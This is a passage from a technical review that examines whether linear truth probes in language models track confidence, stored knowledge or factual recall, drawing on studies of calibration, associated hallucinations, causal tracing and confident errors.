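This pattern fits stored knowledge as well as confidence. A direction that tracked how much the model had stored about a question would give its lowest scores to questions the model had stored nothing about, which are the ones it is most likely to answer with "I don't know". Failed attempts would score higher because the model has stored something relevant to some of them.

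The probe's score seems to rise with how familiar the person in the question is, whether or not the answer is right. Among Mistral 7B's wrong answers about birth years, one of the highest-scoring was that A. A. Milne was born in 1892 (he was born in 1882). Its highest-scoring right answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But these are a handful of extreme cases, and questions about famous people are also easier for any model.

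### A calibrated probe on an overconfident forecaster

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. For each question, the model reads retrieved news articles, reasons in text, and gives an answer with a probability. The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the answer would turn out right, then compared the probe's predictions with the model's stated probabilities on 3,020 forecasts.

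The probe and the model's stated probability ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probability. Forecasts the model gave a probability of about 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those it gave 0.75 came true 44% of the time. The gap in calibration error was larger in two general-purpose models that the researchers didn't train for forecasting. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the error was 0.054 for the probe and 0.287 for the stated probability, and in GLM-4.5-Air it was 0.102 and 0.255.

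The stored-knowledge reading is hard to apply to forecasting, because a model usually can't have stored the outcome of an event that hasn't happened. A probe that predicts whether a forecast is right must use something else, such as the model's confidence or the strength of the evidence in the prompt. When the articles in the prompt mentioned the right answer, the forecasting model was right 86–94% of the time, compared with 26–33% when they didn't. A probe could therefore predict success by detecting whether the articles mention the right answer, without measuring confidence.

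The probe's low calibration error may not mean that the model holds a calibrated probability internally and misreports it, because calibration depends partly on the probe's design. Sarfati and colleagues come close to claiming such misreporting when they describe overconfidence as a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. But in their own comparison of probes on the same model, those that weighted tokens by learned attention ranked forecasts well yet were persistently overconfident, while another design was much better calibrated.

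### Why logistic regression matches average accuracy

Most logistic regression probes include an intercept *b*, a number that shifts every score by the same amount. For answer *i*, with hidden state *h*ᵢ, the probe computes

$$z_i = w\cdot h_i + b, \qquad p_i = \sigma(z_i)$$

Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training chooses *w* and *b* to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

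$$L = -\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

The derivative of σ(*z*) is *p*(1 − *p*), so the derivative of one term of the loss with respect to *z*ᵢ is

$$-y_i(1-p_i) + (1-y_i)\,p_i = p_i - y_i$$

Raising *b* by a small amount raises every *z*ᵢ by the same amount, so the derivative of the whole loss with respect to *b* is the sum of these terms. At the minimum it must be zero:

$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

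The average predicted probability therefore equals the share of right answers in the training data. Many probes include a penalty on large values of *w*, but the result still holds if the penalty leaves out *b*.

This derivation holds whatever the hidden states contain. If they carried no information about correctness, the best choice would be *w* = 0. With 64 right answers out of 100, *b* would be ln(64/36), or about 0.58, and every answer would get the same, perfectly calibrated score of 0.64. The labels could also come from a different model. If *y* recorded whether that model had answered correctly, the average score would equal that model's accuracy.

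Testing on held-out questions from the same dataset doesn't remove the effect, because accuracy there is about the same as in training. But the derivation guarantees only that the probe's average score matches the average accuracy. A probe could give 0.9 to one half of the answers and 0.5 to the other half when 80% and 60% of them are actually correct. Its average of 0.7 would be right, but its calibration error would be 0.1. A probe can have low error across the whole range only if the hidden states contain some information about correctness or its scores barely vary.

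Comparing probes with the model's stated confidence is fairer when both are fitted to labels. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) does this with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to a single score. Before rescaling, the probes had the best calibration, but much of that advantage came from fitting to labels. After rescaling, measures based on the model's output generally had lower calibration error than the probes, although the linear probe kept a small lead on the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome (0.184 against 0.187 for the best output measure).

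### Calibration on a new dataset

If a probe's scale came only from its training labels, the probe should fail on datasets where the model's accuracy is different. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a logistic regression probe on TriviaQA, using the hidden state just before a reasoning model gives its final answer, and applying it to other datasets without refitting. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The "constant" column, calculated for this report, gives the error of a score fixed at the model's TriviaQA accuracy of 0.729.

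| Test data | Accuracy | Error, stated confidence | Error, constant | Error, probe | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.462 | 0.014 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.289 | 0.078 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.075 | 0.705 |
| MATH-500 | 0.944 | 0.045 | 0.215 | 0.398 | 0.864 |

The first row alone is weak evidence, since a constant prediction does even better there. The EntityQuestions result is much stronger evidence. Accuracy fell from 73% to 27%, and the probe's scores fell with it, leaving an error of only 0.014. The intercept stayed fixed, so it can't explain the drop in scores. The hidden states must contain something whose relation to success is nearly the same in both datasets.

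Rescaled stated confidence did not transfer as well as the probe. Xi and colleagues mapped stated confidence to accuracy on TriviaQA with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve. This reduced the error on that dataset to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. On the next three datasets in the table, the error averaged 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. So training on labels does not fully explain the probe's advantage on factual questions.

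The probe's scores were poorly calibrated on MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems. They still ranked answers well, but their error of 0.398 was almost twice that of the constant. Nearly all of this error must be underconfidence, because only 5.6% of the answers were wrong and overconfidence can therefore account for at most 0.056. The low error of the stated confidence is weak evidence of good calibration, since a model whose stated confidence is always near 100% will have a low error whenever about 94% of its answers are right.

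Kadavath and colleagues had similarly found that confidence scores can rank problems well even when their values are inaccurate. When their largest model was trained only on trivia, its P(IK) scores ranked arithmetic problems with an AUROC of 0.928, but their Brier score was 0.194. Including arithmetic and other tasks in training cut the Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained version gave almost every passage a low score, and both its AUROC (0.606) and its Brier score (0.431) were poor.

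Sarfati and colleagues found that whether a probe or the model's stated confidence performs better can depend on the measure used. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence in its solutions to maths problems, then tested it on harder competition problems. A probe ranked its answers better than any output-based measure, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865. But stated confidence, after isotonic rescaling, had a lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

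### Agreement with success rates

A stronger test compares the probe's score for each question with how often the model gets that question right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call agreement between the two "capability calibration". Let μ be the model's success rate on a question, *s* the score and *C* the outcome of one sampled answer, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Then

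$$(s-\mu)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(s-C)^2\big] - \mu(1-\mu)$$

If the model is right 70% of the time, a score of 0.7 is exactly correct. That score would still have an average squared error of 0.21 when graded against single answers, entirely because the model's answers vary by chance. Comparing scores with success rates removes this noise.

Yang and colleagues estimated the model's success rate on each question from 100 samples and trained probes to predict that rate from the question alone. Later studies estimate this rate from fewer samples, such as 20 in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) and 50 in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). Across three models and seven datasets, the probe had a lower squared error than the model's stated confidence in 16 of 21 comparisons. After isotonic rescaling of the stated confidence, the probe had a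 lower error in only 12.

The probe beat rescaled stated confidence on all seven datasets for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct but on none for gpt-oss-20b. The probe's advantage for Olmo varied by dataset. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, rescaling cut the error of Olmo's stated confidence from 0.274 to 0.014, close to the probe's 0.013. On TriviaQA, the error after rescaling was still 0.184, compared with 0.110 for the probe. Olmo's hidden states on TriviaQA therefore clearly contain graded information about success that its stated confidence lacks.

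Xi and colleagues also found that the probe's score rises with how often the model answers a question correctly. They averaged the score over 20 sampled answers to each training question. The correlation between this average and the share of right answers was 0.87 for Qwen3-14B and 0.85 for Ministral-3-8B. For Qwen3-14B, one probe reading estimated a question's success rate about as accurately as grading one answer, with typical errors of 0.229 and 0.239. Grading ten answers reduced the error to 0.077, but ten probe readings reduced it only to 0.187 because most of the probe's error was systematic.

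But a model's success rate can differ from its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example question "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]?" A model that picks numbers at random will be right about 75% of the time, even though it has low confidence in any one answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample has high confidence and a success rate of zero.

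### Answers that are consistently wrong

Xi and colleagues tested consistent errors with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. They refitted the probe on MMLU training questions and asked Qwen3-14B each test question with its options in four different orders. They then grouped the questions by whether the model's most common answer stayed the same.

| Model's answer across the four orders | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Average probe score |
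|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.909 |
| Changes with the order | 0.420 | 0.848 | 0.573 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.044 | 0.889 | 0.674 |

The probe gave consistently wrong answers a higher average score than answers that changed with the order, even though 4% of the first group were right, compared with 42% of the second. A probe that tracked truth would have scored the second group higher. The actual ranking fits a probe that tracks consistency, and it is the clearest evidence that truth probes read the model's confidence.

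The probe was also weak at comparing answers to the same question. On the four factual datasets, its AUROC within questions averaged 0.650 for Qwen3-14B. Counting how often the model gave each answer did about as well, at 0.637. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was also about as accurate as choosing the most common answer.

Consistency doesn't fully explain the probe's scores. The probe gave consistently right answers an average score of 0.909 and consistently wrong ones 0.674, although the model's choice was stable in both groups. The hidden states may contain some information about truth beyond the model's confidence. Alternatively, the model may give its stable right answers a higher token probability than its stable wrong ones, which grouping by option order would not reveal.

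## Do probes read whether the model is recalling something?

A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample may be recalling something real but irrelevant, such as a city it strongly associates with the person in the question. If a truthfulness direction tracks recall, it should score such an error as high as a correctly recalled fact. Testing this requires a measure of recall that doesn't depend on the probe.

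### From a name to an answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) shows how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete factual prompts. For example, a model should continue "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu". In the early layers, the model adds information about Obama to the hidden state at the last token of his name, until it encodes many of his attributes, perhaps including several cities. Attention then brings information to the last token of the prompt, first from the words that specify the relation ("born in the city of") and then from the name. Finally, the model extracts the attribute that fits the relation and predicts it as the next token.

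To test the first step, Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state at the end of the name into scores over the vocabulary, as the model does at its last layer, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the later layers, almost half of these were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they zeroed the output of the small per-token networks in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2, that share fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention steps reduced it by less than 30%.

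To test the second step, they stopped the last token from attending to the name in a window of middle and upper layers, which cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Attention usually extracts the answer too. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention step ranked the final answer first among all tokens. In the hidden state at the name, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting one attribute and not just copying the most prominent one.

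Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, about 1,200 for each model. But these steps don't guarantee that a model extracts the right attribute. Obama taught law in Chicago and began his political career there, so the two names will have appeared together very often in a model's training data. If the model extracts "Chicago", it will complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" correctly but get the sentence about his birth wrong.

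### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues extended this analysis to wrong answers. They took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into a prompt about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed each prompt by choosing the most probable token at every step.

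For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. If *P* is the original distribution and *Q* the one after blocking, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common. A large value means that the answer depended heavily on the name. If the divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, Cheang and colleagues called the error an associated hallucination, and otherwise an unassociated one. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact.)

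| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations are a minority of the errors, but they are more common for well-known people. For people with the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For people with the most-viewed pages, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so almost three in ten errors were associated.

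Inside the model, associated hallucinations resemble correct answers. Corrupting the hidden states at the name or at the last token changed the output about as much for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated hallucinations. This is better evidence than the effect of blocking attention, which the labels partly guarantee. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the average cosine similarity between last-token states was about 0.2 within each of the first two groups and about 0.5 within unassociated hallucinations (identical directions give 1). If little information about the person reaches the last token, the states for different people will mostly reflect the wording their prompts share, which would explain the higher similarity.

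### Detecting the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of hallucination, using 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. The table gives AUROCs, with two measures of confidence for comparison.

| Score | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
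| Probe on last-token state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every score detected unassociated hallucinations well and associated ones poorly, whereas a probe that tracked truth would have done about equally well on both. Unassociated errors are also easy to detect without looking at the model, since using the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page reached 0.87 for LLaMA. Some of the probe's success on these errors may therefore come from question difficulty.

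The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts it had completed correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% for those it had answered correctly. When they trained it to refuse prompts that had led to associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

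*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes a mechanism that could contribute to this pattern. It used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many separate directions, and found directions that detect whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering with them made a model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent facts about unfamiliar ones when it would otherwise have refused. The directions also disrupted the attention that normally carries an entity's attributes to the last token. A model can recognise Obama whether it gives his birthplace as "Honolulu" or "Chicago", so a probe that detects recognition could not tell the two answers apart.

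### Why these results don't separate recall from confidence

The confidence reading predicts nearly all the same results. Cheang and colleagues found that correct answers and associated hallucinations both had low-entropy output distributions, while for unassociated hallucinations the model spread probability over many answers. Recall and confidence therefore varied together across the three groups. The study gives strong evidence against the truth reading, but it can't distinguish the recall reading from the confidence reading.

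The labelling method may strengthen this link. Suppose a model gives ten possible fathers a probability of 0.1 each when the name is blocked. If the name raises one of them to 0.91 and lowers the rest to 0.01, the divergence is 0.55 bits. If it raises one to 0.37 and lowers the rest to 0.07, the divergence is only 0.08 bits. The name determines the top answer in both cases, but the confident error is much more likely to count as associated. Hesitant answers can also have a large divergence if the name moves probability to a different set of people, so the labels don't measure only confidence.

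The best evidence that probes detect something beyond confidence comes from LLaMA's associated hallucinations, where the last-token probe scored 0.69 and token probability scored 0.49. The probe picks up a small signal that token probability doesn't explain. But agreement between samples, which is also a measure of confidence, scored 0.62, so confidence may explain part of the gap.

The labels could account for the rest. All associated hallucinations have a divergence above the average for correct answers, whereas many correct answers must fall below it. Suppose half of the correct answers do, and the other half have the same range of divergences as the associated hallucinations. A score based only on divergence, with smaller values treated as a sign of a correct answer, would rank the correct answer higher in every pair that includes one from the lower half, and would be at chance in the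 other pairs. Its AUROC would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is higher than the probe's, although the score contains no information about truth. The probe was trained on the same two classes, so it could have learned to exploit this difference in divergence.

The probe's position also limits the conclusion. Cheang and colleagues use "last token" to mean the final token of the input, just before the answer begins. The hidden state there can reflect which answer the model is about to give, but the model hasn't yet processed that answer as text. They don't report a probe on the answer's tokens, where many other studies probe for truthfulness. The claim in their title, that internal states mainly reflect recall, is therefore broader than their evidence.

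### Planting a misleading association

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided the labelling problem by creating the associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise they drew it at random. They then trained small models on texts about some of these people and tried to detect false answers.

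As ρ, the strength of the association, increased, the AUROC fell for a linear probe and for several measures based on the model's output. At ρ = 0.9, most methods performed poorly. The same happened when the invented facts were added to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text. Since only the strength of the association changed, this is good evidence that misleading associations cause detectors to fail.

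In real models, Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of an association by how often the entities in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. On SimpleQA, detection methods did worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance for the most strongly linked entities. But the models' stated confidence and the agreement between their sampled answers rose with the overlap. Strengthening an association seems to increase both confidence and recall, so we also can't tell from this design which of the two a probe tracks.

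### Confident answers without recall

A better test would use answers that a model gives confidently without recalling anything about the subject. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) built a set of these for *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. They generated names of people who don't exist, so that the model couldn't have memorised facts about them, and kept the predictions that stayed among the model's top three across at least five paraphrases of the prompt. For example, a model may consistently place a person with a Korean-sounding name in South Korea.

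Saynova and colleagues compared these predictions with facts that the models had probably memorised, using causal tracing. This method runs a model once normally, once with the subject's tokens corrupted, and once with the same corruption but one internal state restored from the normal run. If restoring a state brings back the probability of the answer, that state matters for the prediction. In GPT-2 XL, the middle-layer per-token networks at the subject's last token were decisive only for memorised facts. Stopping the prompt's last token from attending to the subject cut the probability of the answer by about 80% for memorised facts and had little effect on the confident predictions about invented people.

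Guesses were predictions that weren't consistent across paraphrases, so the model wasn't confident in them. Blocking attention to the subject still cut their probability by about 40%. A prediction can therefore have high confidence without depending on the subject, or the reverse.

Researchers could use these datasets to test whether a truth probe tracks recall or confidence. A probe that tracks recall should score memorised facts far above confident predictions about invented people, while one that tracks confidence should score the two about the same. The comparison would need to match answers by probability, because Saynova and colleagues suspected that the memorised facts had higher probabilities. They didn't train a truth probe, but they did train a small network to identify the type of prediction from the results of causal tracing. It was right 72–78% of the time, compared with 25%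 for guessing among the four types, which included ordinary text.

They also found that mixed samples can give misleading results. When they combined memorised facts, confident heuristics and guesses in roughly equal numbers, the average tracing result looked like recall, even though two-thirds of the sample was heuristics and guesses. A probe trained on a similar mixture could also seem to detect recall in general while responding mostly to one part of the data.

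### Do answers and confidence come from the same components?

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the components that produce a model's answer also produce its estimate of whether it knows the answer. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled 32 answers to every question and trained a logistic regression probe to predict the share that were correct. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question, so it used only the question, like the P(IK) probes of Kadavath and colleagues.

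For causal tracing, they restored one location at a time and recorded two numbers: *m*, the probability of the right answer's first token, and *p*, the probe's output. If the same locations matter for both, a restoration should recover the same fraction of each:

$$\frac{\hat m_{\text{restored}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

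Suppose corrupting the subject lowers the probe's output from 0.9 to 0.3 and the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.1. If restoring one location brings the probe's output halfway back, to 0.6, the formula predicts that the probability will also recover halfway, to 0.45.

This prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in *m* (an R² above 0.6) in most cases. Teplica and colleagues also compared it with chance by shuffling the locations 1,000 times for each question. It did better than chance, at the 5% significance level, on 403 of the 414 questions they analysed across the eight models.

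They then ablated (switched off) whole attention steps and per-token networks, and tested whether the change in the probe's output predicted the drop in accuracy. It did so better than chance, measured by randomly shuffling the layers, for 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median R² was only 0.33. The shuffled baseline is also easy to beat. Switching off an early layer can leave a model unable to write coherent language, which would hurt its accuracy and disturb the probe even if the two were otherwise largely unrelated.

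Some overlap follows from the design, because the probe reads the same final hidden state that the model uses to compute its next token. Any component that carries information about the subject to that position can affect both the probe's output and the answer's probability. But the overlap was incomplete. For the question of who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" increased the probe's output but lowered the probability of the right answer, also "Google", below its level in the corrupted run. Attention also often carried the answer and the uncertainty signal to the last position in different layers.

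These results count against the idea that a separate part of the model checks whether its answers are true. They don't favour recall over confidence, since the same components could produce the answer, recall the association and determine how strongly the model prefers that answer. In a smaller experiment with two- to four-digit arithmetic, ablation gave better-than-chance predictions in 11 of 12 cases, so the overlap isn't specific to factual recall.

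The causal tracing excluded the cases that could have shown whether the probe tracks recall or confidence. Teplica and colleagues began with 100 questions per model and kept those for which the model gave the right first token a probability above 5%. This removed almost half of the questions, including every confident error. They did this because the method looks for components that contribute to the right answer, and a confidently wrong model has almost no probability of that answer to restore. Based on one excluded question, about which instrument the trumpeter Terence Blanchard plays, they suggest that the probe may follow the path of the model's wrong answer in such cases. If that holds more generally, the probe tracks whatever the model is about to say, which both recall and confidence would predict.

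### Signals that depend on the question and signals in the answer

A probe on the answer's tokens can draw on both the question and the finished answer. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such probes rely on each, using 12 models and four sets of factual questions. After training a probe, they stopped later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". They called a case question-anchored if this flipped the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't.

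They then deleted the question and gave the model only its own answer. The probe's output changed substantially in question-anchored cases but hardly at all in answer-anchored ones. An answer such as "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education" contains claims that a model could assess without the question. The probe might also respond to less relevant features, such as vague or generic wording.

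Question-anchored cases had higher accuracy and tended to involve better-known people and things. Luo and colleagues conclude that the probe's signal comes through the question when the model has the relevant knowledge and from the answer when it doesn't. This fits the recall account, in which a well-known subject supplies much of the information at the last token.

The difference in accuracy could have a simpler explanation. Suppose a probe rates 50 answers as right, of which 40 are right, and another 50 as wrong, of which 10 are right. If blocking the question makes the probe rate everything as wrong, only the first 50 ratings change. Those answers form the question-anchored group, so 80% of that group is right, compared with 20% of the answer-anchored group, even though the probe used the same mechanism throughout. Ruling this out would require comparing the two groups separately among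 answers the probe first rated as right and among those it first rated as wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction is useful. A second probe could distinguish the two groups from the original hidden states, with AUROCs of 0.75–0.93 for the three models in the main results. Using this probe to choose between two specialised truth probes raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.89 to 0.92 on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. Combining two ordinary probes left the AUROC at 0.89.

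In the same experiments, how the probe compared with confidence depended on both the dataset and the measure of confidence. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, the lowest raw score among the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.85, close to the ordinary probe's 0.89. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the lowest raw score had an AUROC of 0.61 and the probe 0.82. But when Luo and colleagues converted the raw scores to probabilities and again took the lowest, the AUROC on PopQA was only 0.61. Using only this second measure would make the probe's signal on PopQA appear to go far beyond confidence.

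### How a truth direction could form on top of recall

A probe on answer tokens might also detect whether the answer matches what the model recalls. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a direction of this kind can form in a very small model. The paper starts from the idea that false statements tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles, about 2.1% of the events with a definite label were described as not having happened. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as they would by chance. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the next statement better.

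Their artificial training data turn this into a simple rule. Each example contains a subject, its attribute, a second subject and that subject's attribute, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of example it is reading reduces the model's average loss on the last token by

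$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

which is largest when half of the examples are true. The model receives no labels, so the only reason for it to represent truth is that doing so improves prediction.

In a one-layer model with 99% true examples, training had two phases. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a direction that separated true examples from false ones appeared only after about 7,500 batches, rather suddenly. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute of the second subject when the first statement was false. The same two phases occurred in somewhat larger models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on English sentences about real facts.

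A simplified version of the model shows how the direction works. Write *e* for the vector that represents an entity as input and *u* for the one that represents it as a prediction. After "France", the model adds a prediction of Paris and subtracts the input vector for France. After an attribute, it does the reverse: it adds the input vector for the country to which the attribute belongs and subtracts the prediction of the attribute. With every weight set to 1, the true and false statements give

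$$\text{France, Paris: } -e_{\text{France}}+u_{\text{Paris}}+e_{\text{France}}-u_{\text{Paris}}=0$$

$$\text{France, Rome: } -e_{\text{France}}+u_{\text{Paris}}+e_{\text{Italy}}-u_{\text{Rome}}$$

The true statement cancels completely, while the false one leaves a vector of length 2. The model then normalises its hidden state by dividing it by its length. If the rest of the state has length 1 and is at right angles to this vector, normalisation leaves that part unchanged after a true statement but shrinks it to 1/√5, about 0.45, after a false one. The scores for the next attribute shrink too, which makes the model's prediction less confident. Normalisation also makes true and false statements separable along a line.

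In this model, the truth direction depends on recall but doesn't measure it. The model recalls Paris after "France" whether the statement is true or false, and the direction reflects whether the next word matches what was recalled. "True" here means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data, so a falsehood the model had learned as fact would also count as true. This is a version of the stored-knowledge reading, but the direction is also closely tied to confidence, because the model uses the truth of one statement to set its confidence in the next.

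Ravfogel and colleagues think this is one possible mechanism, and probably not the only one. Their artificial data have a single relation and random errors, while real text has many relations and its errors are often plausible. They found related behaviour in Llama-3-8B, where the correct final word of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false hidden states generally raised the correct word's probability again. This shows that the direction affects predictions, but not that Llama computes it by cancellation.

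The mechanism would explain why Cheang and colleagues found so little information about truth at the end of the prompt, where there is no answer yet to compare with what the model recalls. It also predicts that moving the probe to the answer will help with only some associated hallucinations. If the model recalls "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace and then writes "Chicago", the two agree, and the answer should score as true. The probe could detect the error only if reading the finished sentence leads the model to retrieve "Honolulu". Comparing probe scores on the answer tokens of associated hallucinations and of correct answers with equal confidence would test this.

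## Can a probe tell when the model is confidently wrong?

Confident errors are the most direct way to test whether a probe tracks confidence or stored knowledge. Among answers the model gives with equal confidence, a probe that tracks only confidence separates right from wrong no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). A probe that tracks stored knowledge should score a wrong answer lower than a right one whenever the model has stored the right fact.

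The stored-knowledge reading doesn't predict that a probe will catch every confident error, because the model may have stored a falsehood. Suppose the model has stored the right fact for a share *f* of its confident errors. If a probe ranks these errors below every confident right answer and is at chance on the others, then

$$\text{AUROC} = f + \tfrac12(1-f) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{f}{2}$$

With *f* = 0.4, the AUROC is 0.7. A probe with a weak signal on every error could also reach 0.7, so we can't tell from the AUROC alone which kind of probe produced it. A sharper test needs errors on facts the model is known to have stored.

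### Confident errors on facts the model knows

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected errors of this kind from seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They tested each model's knowledge by prompting it with three worked examples followed by a trivia question. For each question, they generated one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, and sampled five more. They kept the questions that the model consistently answered correctly.

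They then asked the same questions in a different context. In one version, the question followed a message written as if by a child who wanted help with a school project. In the other, the prompt described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and the model had to give Bob's answers. If the model now answered wrongly, they counted this as an error despite knowledge.

They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable candidates for that token, and by semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and is low when most of the probability falls on one meaning. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated errors from correct answers in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of the cut-off.

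That share depends on the cut-off, but many errors were well above it. With the child's message, about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions. Of the TriviaQA questions that the instruction-tuned Mistral got confidently wrong in either context, it got 36% confidently wrong in both, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues put the share of confident errors despite knowledge at 9–43%.

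The Alice and Bob prompt describes Alice as the smarter student and says that Bob only needs to pass, so a wrong answer may be a good prediction of what Bob would write. The child's message also produced confident errors, even though it contains no weaker student, so role-play can't explain all of them.

Many other errors are less confident than they look. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* measures probability on a single token, but a model may spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* adds up the probabilities of these wordings for Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16–47% of the instruction-tuned models' errors, the right answer had substantial probability, and this share rose with model size. A probe that detects such an error may be using information that is also in the output probabilities, so outperforming single-token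 probability doesn't prove that the probe has found hidden knowledge.

### Right answers that the model rarely gives

Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" even though the model gave "BMW" a much higher probability, also measured how well probes and outputs rank answers in general. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the right answer if it was missing. They computed how often the probe and the output-based scores each ranked a right answer above a wrong one.

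The output-based scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), which is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The probe outperformed the best of these scores by an average of 40% in relative terms across the three models. If the best output-based score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

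Question difficulty can't explain the gap, because each pair contains two answers to the same question. Training may explain some of it, since the probe learned from labelled answers about the same four relations, while the output scores used no labels. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on correct answers could remove a probe's advantage.

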